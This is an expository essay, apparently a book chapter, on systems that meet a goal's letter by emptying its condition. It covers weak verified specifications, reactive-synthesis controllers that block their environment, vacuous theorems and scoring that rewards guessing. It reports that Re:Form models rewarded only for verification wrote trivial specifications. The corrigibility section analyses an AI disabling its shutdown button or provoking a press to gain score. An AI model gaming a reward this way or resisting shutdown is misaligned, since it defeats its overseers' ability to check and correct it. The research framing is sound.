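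Vempaty and colleagues included "n ≥ 1" in their rule so that a method without postconditions would not pass vacuously. The clause is redundant, because a condition that must hold "for some i" already fails when there are no postconditions. It would be needed if the rule required every postcondition to mention the specification.

Their system enforces this test on every component it verifies, but weak specifications still get through. In one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests, and in another, 229 of 1,545 did. Errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests, looking among other things at whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed this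 stricter check.

Missing postconditions also occur outside Dafny. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.7% of 14,936 verified specifications for Java methods had no postcondition. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 35.7% across groups of prompts, and older tools that use no language model also produced specifications without postconditions.

Houdini, one of these older tools, generates many candidate conditions from templates, then deletes each one that the verifier refutes until all the remaining conditions pass. It therefore makes "every condition holds" true by removing the conditions that fail. Deleting them is sensible when the code is fixed, because a false description of the code is useless, but it also makes a high pass rate no achievement. Houdini produced verified specifications for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, compared with 68.3% for the best use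 of a language model, but 16.7% of Houdini's verified specifications across two benchmarks had no postcondition.

A specification can also cover too few inputs. Misu and colleagues give the example of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this specification:

- Precondition: the character lies between "A" and "z" in the computer's character order.
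- Postcondition: if the character is a lower-case letter, the result is an upper-case letter.

The verifier accepted the specification even though its precondition is too strong and its postcondition is too weak. The precondition shrinks the domain unnecessarily by excluding characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition allows any result for "B", because its "if" part is false for that input, and it allows the method to return "Q" for "a". Only 35.6% of the verified specifications in the study both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

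### When training rewards verification

Training can make weak specifications more common if it rewards a model for passing the verifier. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and Dafny verified it. The models learned to leave out clauses that Dafny could not prove and to write others that were trivially true, such as "abc" = "abc" or a condition followed by "or true".

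One program looks for a princess, marked "p", in a grid. The model trained on this reward wrote a postcondition that only limits the range of the coordinates, so the program could return the position of an empty cell and still satisfy it.

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference, which another language model had written. A generated specification earned it by meeting two conditions:

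1. Pre(reference) → Pre(generated)
2. Pre(reference) → (Post(generated) → Post(reference))

The first condition requires the generated specification to cover every input that the reference covers, so a contradictory precondition fails if the reference allows at least one input. The second requires the generated postcondition to be at least as demanding as the reference postcondition on those inputs, so a postcondition of "true" fails unless the reference postcondition also holds for every output.

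A postcondition that no output can satisfy would meet the second condition vacuously, because "Post(generated)" would never be true. The comparison therefore needs the ordinary verification step, which rules out such postconditions because Dafny cannot prove that a working program satisfies them.

The table gives results for the largest model, which had 14 billion parameters. The first row shows its performance after training on examples but before training with rewards.

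| Training | Dafny verified the result | Specification at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reward for verification and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the verification rate by almost 30 percentage points but raised the share of strong specifications by only 3. When the reward also depended on strength, slightly fewer results passed the verifier, but many more of those that did were informative. Strength is judged against a reference, so a weak reference would let weak specifications earn the reward.

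Trivial specifications were rare after this second kind of training. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a smaller model and found 60 weak specifications, 51 that Dafny could not verify and 4 trivial ones. Three of the trivial specifications had "true" as a postcondition, and the fourth compared a value with itself. These counts cover only failures, so they are not directly comparable with the 94.7% of HumanEval programs that had no postcondition. They do suggest that a suitable reward can nearly eliminate empty specifications while leaving many that are too weak.

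### Testing the specification on examples

People often have no reference specification to compare with, but they can still test a specification on examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 581 tasks based on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The models had to write only the specification for each task. The researchers converted each specification into runnable code and tried it on four types of example.

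| Example | A good specification | Fault the example can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accepts it | A precondition that is contradictory or too strict |
| Invalid input | Rejects it | A precondition that is too loose |
| Valid input with a correct output | Accepts it | A postcondition that is too strict |
| Valid input with a wrong output | Rejects it | A postcondition that is missing or too weak |

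Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing invalid, and complete if it accepts everything valid. The specification for LC0033 is unsound, which a tester could discover by checking whether it accepts the wrong output [] for the input [5, 3, 5].

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every example in 77.8% of tasks. Other leading models did so in 51.1% to 57.8% of tasks, and open-source models in 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed to write passing specifications for problems they could program correctly. Success rates fell as the researchers added more examples, so some of the specifications that passed probably still contain errors.

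Asking another language model to read the specification is easier but less reliable. In the same study, a language-model judge missed 26% of the failures that the examples revealed.

### Theorems with contradictory hypotheses

Examples are harder to find for many mathematical theorems, because a suitable example may be an infinite sequence. Mei and Douglas (2026) encountered this problem in *Beyond LLM Judge*, when they used AI agents to translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), which are the complex numbers z = x + iy for which C(z) = 0. It orders the zeros with positive x and y by increasing distance from 0 and gives approximate formulas for x and y far along this sequence.

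The Lean translation instead required x to increase at each step. Every language-model judge in the study accepted this version, and the proof compiled. However, no list can satisfy its hypotheses:

1. The list must contain every zero with positive x and y.
2. Some of these zeros lie closer and closer to the real axis, so their y values approach 0.
3. The function has a mirror symmetry, so if x + iy is a zero, y + ix is one too.
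4. The mirror images of the zeros in step 2 therefore have real parts that approach 0.
5. If x increases along the list, the first zero must have the smallest real part. But some mirror image has a smaller one.

The formulas for x and y could therefore have been completely wrong, and Lean would still have accepted the proof.

Mei and Douglas caught the error with a mechanical check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, a made-up statement about which Lean has no information, and leaves the hypotheses and proof unchanged. If the proof still compiles, it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because it derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The hardware engineers did something similar when they replaced "ack" with "false", but they checked the altered statement from scratch instead of rerunning an existing proof.

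For that reason, the check can miss a vacuous theorem. Suppose the conclusion is "A and B", and the proof first splits it into A and B, then derives a contradiction in each part. VacQ cannot be split this way, so the altered proof fails to compile and the check does not flag the theorem, even though its hypotheses are contradictory. A mathematician can rule out a contradiction more reliably by proving that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses.

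Mei and Douglas also flag theorems that Lean can prove with its simplest commands. This produces false alarms because some good theorems follow directly from a definition. In a collection of 617 research-level statements, their vacuity checks flagged 12, of which 4 had real defects and 8 were false alarms. They could not use the VacQ check on two other collections, which had no finished proofs. The Fresnel theorem shows that VacQ can find an error that every judge missed, but the evidence is too limited to estimate how common such errors are.

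A mistranslation can also make a theorem false instead of vacuous, and a faithful translation can copy an error from its source. Mei and Douglas found a statement that implied that a single constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for all small z. No such constant exists, because C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. An agent will fail to prove a false statement, which gives someone a reason to recheck the statement. But contradictory hypotheses make a theorem easier to prove, so a project that keeps whatever its agents prove will tend to collect vacuous theorems.

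## Systems that satisfy a conditional goal by preventing its condition

A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is vacuous from the start, but a goal's condition can be reasonable when a designer writes it and fail later because of something the system does. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises a team's owners that the team will win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

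The promise has the form "if the assumption A holds, deliver the guarantee G". A designer who writes such a goal wants it to be true of every run of the system:

for every run w that the system allows, if A holds in w, then G holds in w

The domain of this goal is the set of runs in which the assumption holds. A system that can influence the assumption can shrink that domain, or empty it by making the assumption fail in every run. In a finished design, a model checker can detect an empty domain as a form of antecedent failure. The risk is greater when a program writes the design, because the program accepts any design that makes the formula true.

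### How a program builds a controller

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a formula that describes how it should behave. Engineers often develop a safety-critical system twice, first as a formal specification and then as an implementation. Reactive synthesis is meant to make the second step unnecessary, according to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024).

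The synthesis program treats the task as a game between the system and its environment, which includes everything outside the controller, such as other machines and human users. In each round, the environment sets the input signals, then the system reads them and sets the output signals. The rounds go on forever and produce a run, and the system wins if the run satisfies the formula. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing outputs that wins against every possible sequence of inputs. If such a strategy exists, it becomes the controller; otherwise, the program reports that the specification is unrealizable.

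Many tasks are impossible in an environment that can do anything at all, so designers add assumptions about it. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the logic of single runs, with operators such as G ("always"), F ("now or later") and X ("at the next step"). For specifications in LTL, deciding whether a controller exists can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a simpler form, called generalized reactivity(1) or GR(1):

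(GF a₁ and … and GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ and … and GF gₙ)

A GR(1) specification is a conditional with assumptions on the left and guarantees on the right. Each assumption or guarantee has the form "GF a", which means that a happens infinitely often. Separate rules limit the moves that the environment and the system may make at each step. For specifications of this form, synthesis takes time only singly exponential in the number of signals. Engineers have used GR(1) synthesis for robots and parts of computer chips.

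### A controller that grants nothing

Bloem and colleagues show how a controller can copy the coach. In their example, the environment makes requests, r, and the system issues grants, g:

(GF r and G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The part "¬r W g" means that there is no request until a grant comes, or no request ever if no grant comes. The whole formula means that if requests keep coming, and the environment never repeats a request before it gets a grant, the system must grant every request at the next step.

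A controller that grants each request at the next step satisfies the formula. So does a controller that never grants anything:

1. If the environment never makes a request, the first assumption fails, because requests do not keep coming.
2. If the environment makes a request, the second assumption forbids another one until there is a grant.
3. No grant ever comes. If the environment makes a second request anyway, the second assumption fails.
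4. If the environment waits instead, it has made only one request in the whole run, so the first assumption fails.

At least one assumption fails in every run, so the formula is always true. The environment in this example is ready to make requests, but the controller prevents both assumptions from holding.

The table shows how three approaches rank the possible outcomes. Only the order within each column matters.

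| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain "if A, then G" | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Holds | Fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fails | Holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fails | Fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain reading, a coach who loses with an injured player does as well as one who wins with a healthy team. Error-resilient synthesis gives the coach a reason to win whether or not anyone is injured. But it ranks losing with an injured player above losing with a healthy team, so a coach who expects to lose still has a reason to injure someone. Only the cooperative ranking places losing with a healthy team above losing with an injured player.

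Bloem and colleagues propose four aims for a good system:

- **Be correct.** Deliver the guarantee whenever the assumption holds.
- **Don't be lazy.** Deliver as much of the guarantee as possible even when the assumption fails.
- **Never give up.** If success is impossible in the worst case, try anyway, because the worst case may not happen.
- **Cooperate.** Allow or help the environment to meet the assumption.

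Bloem and colleagues illustrate two of their four aims, not being lazy and not giving up, with a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, a merely correct controller may stop serving all of them. A controller that isn't lazy would respond a little more slowly or turn away the extra plane. The system might even be able to handle far more than 100 planes as long as they don't all declare an emergency at once, so it shouldn't give up when the limit is exceeded. The plain formula guarantees only correctness, and none of the methods they surveyed achieved all four aims.

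Preventing the assumption from holding can be acceptable if the environment really is an opponent, since the designer may want the environment to fail. It is a problem when the environment stands for the rest of a larger system whose parts are supposed to work together.

### The robot that parks in the way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) show in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that a real tool produces such controllers. Their example is a maze with six cells and two robots. The tool must build a controller for one robot, and the other is part of the environment.

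| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Controlled robot's goal | Free | Other robot's goal |
| Lower row | Other robot's goal and starting cell | Free | Controlled robot's goal and starting cell |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the robots can change rows only in the middle. In each round, the other robot moves first, then the controlled one. Each can move at most one cell, and only into an unoccupied cell. The controlled robot must keep visiting both of its goals. It couldn't do so if the other robot stopped in the middle forever, so the designer assumes that the other robot also keeps visiting both of its own goals.

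Majumdar and colleagues gave this task to slugs, an open-source tool for GR(1) synthesis. If the other robot stays in its corner in the first round, the resulting controller moves the controlled robot into the lower middle cell and leaves it there, which traps the other robot. If the other robot sets off at once, the controlled robot waits for it to reach the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there forever, so the other robot can never return to one of its goals. The controlled robot doesn't reach its upper goal either, but the specification no longer requires it to.

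A useful controller also exists. The controlled robot waits until the other one has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower middle cell. Once the other robot reaches the upper right corner, the controlled robot moves up and then left to its own goal. The two then return in the same way.

To exclude the parking robot, Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. After any finite part of a run, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its assumptions. If "beginnings" means all the finite opening parts of a set of runs, the requirement is:

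beginnings of all runs the controller allows = beginnings of those allowed runs in which the assumptions hold

The parking robot violates this requirement as soon as it parks, because the other robot can then never return to the lower left cell. The useful controller meets the requirement because the other robot can leave its corner at any time, even though it may stay there forever and break the assumption.

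### Why the requirement needs more than one run

A designer cannot add non-conflictingness to an LTL formula as another guarantee, because LTL formulas describe one run at a time. For example, a run in which the other robot never leaves its corner does not show whether the robot was trapped or merely stayed put, since that depends on what else could have happened.

A condition on single runs is a universal goal whose domain is the set of runs the controller allows, so removing runs can never make it false. Non-conflictingness is not such a condition, because removing runs can make it false. Majumdar and colleagues describe a system that can circle through three states or leave the circle to reach the environment's goal. The system is non-conflicting because it can always leave. If one keeps only the run that circles forever, the system can no longer reach the goal, so it is no longer non-conflicting.

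Branching logics, which can describe alternative futures, can express the requirement. For a single environment goal a, the requirement is written AG EF a, which means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to a.

### What a considerate controller costs

The usual GR(1) algorithm computes the positions from which the system can win. Ehlers and Khalimov explain that it lets the system move to three kinds of position: one where it has reached its current goal, one closer to that goal, and one where it waits, possibly forever, for the environment to reach a goal of its own. Waiting is reasonable when the other robot is on its way, but the algorithm also lets the controlled robot wait for the other robot to reach a cell that the controlled robot itself occupies.

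Majumdar and colleagues change the rule for waiting so that a waiting position counts only if at least one possible next move, by whichever side is to move, leads towards the system's goal. This adds a fourth level of repeated calculation to the three in the usual algorithm. When either algorithm handles whole sets of positions at once, its worst-case number of steps grows with the square of the number of positions.

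The new algorithm was slower in practice, by a factor of about ten in the original type of maze. The table compares the controllers that the two algorithms produced. A controller's states are the situations it has to distinguish.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
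| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 second | 2,144 states, 4 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

The usual algorithm's controller blocked the other robot in all five mazes. Blocking takes far fewer states than sharing the passage, so a designer who chose the smallest correct controller would choose a blocking one. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a version in which the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled one, which made blocking impossible. In the 3 × 20 maze, the usual algorithm's controller then had 3,926 states and the new algorithm's had 6,000. Most of the earlier difference in size therefore arose because the new controller shared the passage and the usual one blocked it. The new algorithm still took 163 seconds, compared with 37 for the usual one.

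Non-conflictingness guarantees only that the environment has some way to succeed, and the real environment may not be able to use it. Suppose the other robot must return to the lower left cell to recharge before it can reach the upper right corner. While the controlled robot waits in the passage for the other robot to reach that corner, the other robot cannot get back to its charger. The controller still counts as non-conflicting because the designer's model left out the battery.

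### A stricter reading of "if"

GR(1) tools already use a stricter form of implication than ordinary logic does, based on the difference between safety and liveness properties. A safety property, such as "the robots never collide", fails at a definite moment. A liveness property, such as "the robot keeps returning to its goal", has no such moment, because the robot may always return later. Under this stricter form, the system loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption.

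This blocks the trick in the original request example. When the system fails to grant the first request at the next step, it breaks a safety guarantee. The environment has made only one request by then, which breaks no safety assumption, so the system loses.

But suppose the designer relaxes the guarantee from "grant every request at the next step" to "grant every request eventually":

(GF r and G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → F g)

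As Bloem and colleagues point out, the controller that never grants anything now wins again. It has not broken the guarantee at any moment, since a grant could still come later, and the environment still cannot keep making requests without breaking its own rule. The strict reading does not rule out the parking robot either, because the goals in the maze are also liveness properties.

### Finding the fault in the specification

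A designer can also look for the problem before building anything. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, add a guarantee that no system can meet, GF false, and find the positions from which the system can still win, which it can do only by making an assumption fail. The method resembles the vacuity test that replaces "ack" with "false", but the designer applies it to the specification.

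In one of Ehlers and Raman's examples, a robot has to travel back and forth between two corners of a workspace it shares with a second robot. To prevent a standoff, the designer assumes that when the robots are next to each other and the first does not move, the second eventually will. They found positions in which the first robot could pin the second against the edge and so make the assumption fail. They then changed the assumption so that it also counts as met whenever the robot is in the top row. The task remained possible, and the first robot could no longer force the assumption to fail from any position.

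In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert call specifications with this fault non-well-separated. They show how to find a minimal set of assumptions that causes it, so the designer knows which assumptions to examine. D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in 2013, which requires that the environment be able to meet its assumptions whatever the system does. Bloem and colleagues explain that a tool can test this by swapping the two sides of the game and checking whether the environment can win. The rule would remove the incentive to block, but it would also reject the maze, where one robot can always block the other. Dropping the assumption to satisfy the rule would make the task impossible.

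### Degrees of cooperation

In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer rank controllers by how well they treat the environment. Their example is an IT company that has promised a customer that whenever the computer breaks, the company will eventually deliver a new one, or a technician will come to fix it and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that any blocked road to the customer eventually clears, and that a technician who can get there and keeps working will eventually fix the computer. It doesn't mention that the company itself could block the road.

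| What the company does | Is the promise certain to be kept? | Can the assumptions still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | No | No |
| Blocks the road but delivers printing supplies | No, but it is if the computer recovers by itself | No |
| Leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies | Only if the assumptions hold | Yes |
| Blocks the road but delivers new computers | Yes | No |
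| Leaves the road open and delivers new computers | Yes | Yes |

All five satisfy "if the assumptions hold, keep the promise". The company that sends a technician meets the same standard as a non-conflicting controller. It respects the assumptions, while the company that blocks the road but delivers new computers makes sure the customer has a computer. Neither company is better in every respect, so the designer has to decide which property matters more.

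The full ranking has 14 levels. The synthesis method finds the highest level that the system can secure at the start, and moves to a higher one later if the environment's behaviour allows it. For example, a controller may have to ask the environment to complete a task that the environment could fail. Once the environment has completed it, the controller can avoid asking again, so that the assumptions can still be met. The method accepts any LTL formula. Like ordinary LTL synthesis, it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the method of Majumdar and colleagues is faster because it handles only GR(1).

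### Asking for a witness

Non-vacuous synthesis instead builds vacuity checking into the search for a controller. For each part of the formula that the checker would replace, the controller must allow at least one run that shows the part matters. In model checking, such a run is called an interesting witness.

The method addresses a milder fault than blocking. In *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023) used three synthesis tools to generate an arbiter, a controller that shares a resource between two processes. The arbiter must never serve both at once and must eventually grant every request. All three tools returned one that ignores requests and serves the processes in turn. Like the traffic light that changes at regular intervals, this arbiter breaks no rule, but it wastes turns on processes that have made no request.

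Non-vacuous synthesis would require a run in which the arbiter eventually stops granting access to a process that has stopped asking. In tests on three kinds of arbiter, the method's developers deleted requirements from complete specifications, and the method still found controllers that met the deleted requirements. However, it can't recover every missing requirement. Some formulas also have no best controller, because a larger one can always provide more witnesses.

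Balachander and colleagues let the user supply the examples instead. Two short examples were enough for their arbiter. In the first, neither process requests access and neither gets it, then each requests access in turn and the arbiter grants it immediately. In the second, both processes request access at once and the arbiter grants their requests one after the other. The program generalised these examples into a simple arbiter that responds to requests.

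A witness requirement protects against blocking less well than non-conflictingness does. It would rule out the controller that never grants anything, because none of that controller's runs meets the assumptions. But a controller could allow a single run in which the assumptions hold and block the environment in every other run. In their work on cooperation, Bloem and colleagues leave goals of the form "there is some good run" out of their main ranking because the system may behave in any way once the environment departs from that run. Non-conflictingness requires a way to meet the assumptions after every possible beginning.

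*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) keeps to the stronger standard. Its controllers never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even when they could. The paper also offers faster ways to detect specifications that would permit such blocking. Ehlers and Khalimov's 2024 method extends the efficient GR(1) approach to all LTL formulas and is roughly ten times faster than a standard alternative. But it checks only whether the system can make the formula true, so the system can still do that by blocking the environment's assumptions.

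### An AI with a shutdown button

The environment can also be a person. Bloem and colleagues mention a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's steering. It must keep the flight smooth if the pilot steers sensibly, but those forces also affect how the pilot steers. A stabiliser that made the pilot steer wildly would meet its specification.

A synthesis program has no preference between carrying out a conditional goal and preventing its condition, but an agent with another goal may have a reason to prevent the condition. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an AI that should shut down if people press a button. This instruction is satisfied in any run where nobody presses the button. The AI is scored on its ordinary task if there is no press and on shutting down if there is one, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score.

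Suppose the ordinary task is worth 10 to an AI and shutting down is worth 0. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button subtracts 1 from the total. If the AI leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, its expected value is 10 − 1 = 9, so it does. Making shutdown more attractive can cause the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, the expected value of leaving the button alone is 15. If the AI can get someone to press the button, and doing so also subtracts 1, the expected value is 19.

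One reply, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed earlier, is utility indifference. The designer compensates the AI for whatever it loses when someone presses the button:

score after a press = shutdown score + expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score after a press

In the first example, this is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. The AI now expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to disable it.

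But an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button. If the button breaks, the AI won't use any resources to repair it. If a slightly better way to do the ordinary task happens to disconnect the button, the AI will choose that way. It also has no reason to prepare for a safe shutdown. Suppose it builds a helper program that would keep running after a press. The helper lowers the expected shutdown score, but the formula subtracts that score, so the compensation rises by the same amount.

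Soares and colleagues also found that the compensation can reward the AI for causing a press. Suppose the task has an equal chance of being worth 20 or 0, so its expected value is 10. The AI arranges for someone to press the button exactly when the task is about to fail. The task now succeeds whenever nobody presses the button, so the expected normal score without a press is 20. The AI gets 20 when the task succeeds and 20 in compensation when it doesn't, although the task goes no better than before. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Their revised formula instead uses the score the AI would have gotten if nobody had pressed the button in the same circumstances. The average in this example would again be 10, and the AI would gain nothing from the arrangement. The revision does not give the AI a reason to keep the button working or to build helpers that obey it, and they left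 the problem open.

Non-conflictingness would help with part of this problem by requiring that people can still press the button at every point, which rules out disconnecting it. However, the AI could still talk them out of pressing it, because the requirement is only that they can press it, not that they are likely to.

### Conditions in contract law

Contract law also deals with cases like the coach's. Suppose someone agrees to buy a house if a bank approves a mortgage, then regrets the deal and never applies for one. No bank approves a mortgage, so on a literal reading of the contract, the buyer doesn't have to buy the house.

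Section 162 of the German Civil Code rules out this reading. If a party who would be disadvantaged by a condition being met prevents it in bad faith, the law treats the condition as met. American courts reach a similar result through the prevention doctrine. Under section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a party generally cannot rely on the failure of a condition if its own breach contributed materially to that failure. The breach can be a failure to make a reasonable effort, such as not applying for the mortgage.

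In the terms of reactive synthesis, the law replaces "if A, then G" with:

(A holds, or the system wrongly prevented A) → G

Non-conflictingness forbids the system from blocking the environment, while the legal rule doesn't forbid it but removes the benefit. Under the legal rule, the IT company that blocks the road would still owe the customer a working computer, and the coach who injures a player would still owe the owners a win.

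Section 162 also covers the reverse case, in which a party who would benefit from the condition being met brings it about in bad faith. The law then treats the condition as not met. This rule would cover an AI that provoked someone into pressing its button so that it could collect a higher shutdown score.

Both rules depend on judging whether the interference was wrongful. A buyer who applies for a mortgage and is refused because they lost their job has also contributed to the refusal, but not in bad faith. A court can examine afterwards what the buyer did and why, but a synthesis program would need a definition of wrongful interference in advance that covers every possible move. In the maze, for example, the definition would have to let the controlled robot occupy the passage for as long as it needs to get through, but no longer.

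## Accuracy scores that count only the questions a system answers

A system that answers questions can shrink the domain of its own goal without blocking anyone's way, because it can decline the questions it might get wrong. The goal "no answer given was wrong" covers only the set A of questions that the system answers:

for all q in A, the answer to q is right

A system that answers nothing makes A empty and so meets the goal. But declining to answer is often sensible. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should refer the patient to a specialist, and a program that sorts mail should pass an illegible envelope to a person. Designers want a system that declines some questions but not too many, so they need a score that separates such a system from one that declines too often.

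### The error rate and the answer rate

Selective prediction is prediction by a system that may decline. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a pair of functions. The first, f, produces an answer for each input x. The second, g, equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines. Two numbers then describe its performance:

answer rate = answers given / all questions

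error among answers = wrong answers / answers given

Suppose a system would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it can rank its answers by confidence. The table shows what happens if it gives all 100 answers, the 50 it is most confident in, only the top one, or none.

| Answered | Right | Wrong | Error among answers | Accuracy over all 100 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
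| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 8% | 46% | 42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, the error rate is 0 divided by 0, as is the share of people fed when the register is empty. Answering one question gives the lowest error rate, answering all of them gives the highest accuracy, and answering half gives the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones.

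A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among a system's answers against its answer rate. According to *SelectiveNet* (2019), which describes a neural network with a built-in option to decline, this curve gives the system's entire performance profile. In the example, the error rate rises from 0% at an answer rate of 1% to 8% at 50% and 30% at 100%. If the system's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the curve would be flat, because declining 50 questions at random would leave about 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which is still 30% error. Declining lowers the error rate only if the system tends to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

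### A minimum answer rate or a price on declining

One standard repair is to set a minimum answer rate and then minimize errors among the answers. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the minimum as a way to prevent a system from rejecting too many cases. The minimum has to be above zero, which excludes the undefined row. Designers can instead set a maximum error rate and then maximize the number of answers. A system that answers nothing would then be the best choice only if every other option exceeded the limit.

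A minimum answer rate leaves the system free to choose which questions to skip. A medical system that must answer 90% of patients' questions could decline every question from the 10% who have a rare disease.

The other repair puts a price on declining. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and declining costs c. If the system's answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p < c, or:

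p > 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know its exact confidence, since it would answer at either 88% or 96%.

With that penalty for declining, the four rows of the table have total penalties of 30, 14, 19.8 and 20, and answering half the questions gives the lowest total. A silent system is now penalized, but less than one that answers everything, so penalizing declined questions does not always put the silent system last. The penalty can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a designer could set a higher one for declining an urgent question.

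The same reasoning gives a threshold for any scoring rule. Let a right answer earn r points, a wrong answer lose w points and no answer earn d points. Answering is better than declining when pr − (1 − p)w > d, which rearranges to:

p > (d + w)/(r + w)

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | No answer | Answer when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Net score | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
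| Penalty of 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| Errors only | 0 | −1 | 0 | 100%, so never |

A system scored on ordinary accuracy does better on average by guessing than by not answering, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. If the score counts only errors, answering can never improve it, even when the answer is certain to be right.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

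Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary scoring helps keep hallucinations common. It compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank. If two models know the same things, and one admits when it is unsure while the other guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so models keep guessing.

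Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could score it below an answer containing factual errors. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the collection of software faults, which scores a wrong repair the same as an admission of uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, which can add to the problem.

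*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Error among answers | 57% | 79% |
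| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

The older o4-mini has higher accuracy but does worse on both of the other measures. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so it had been declining some questions it could get right. But its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, which means almost ten additional wrong answers for each additional right one.

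They also tried a simple safeguard on four more capable models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. This lowered accuracy and raised the net score for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, while its net score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The experiment doesn't measure how often developers make such choices, so it is better evidence that the incentive exists than that leaderboards keep hallucinations common.

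### Leaderboards that penalise errors

Some newer benchmarks do penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. The main score is:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

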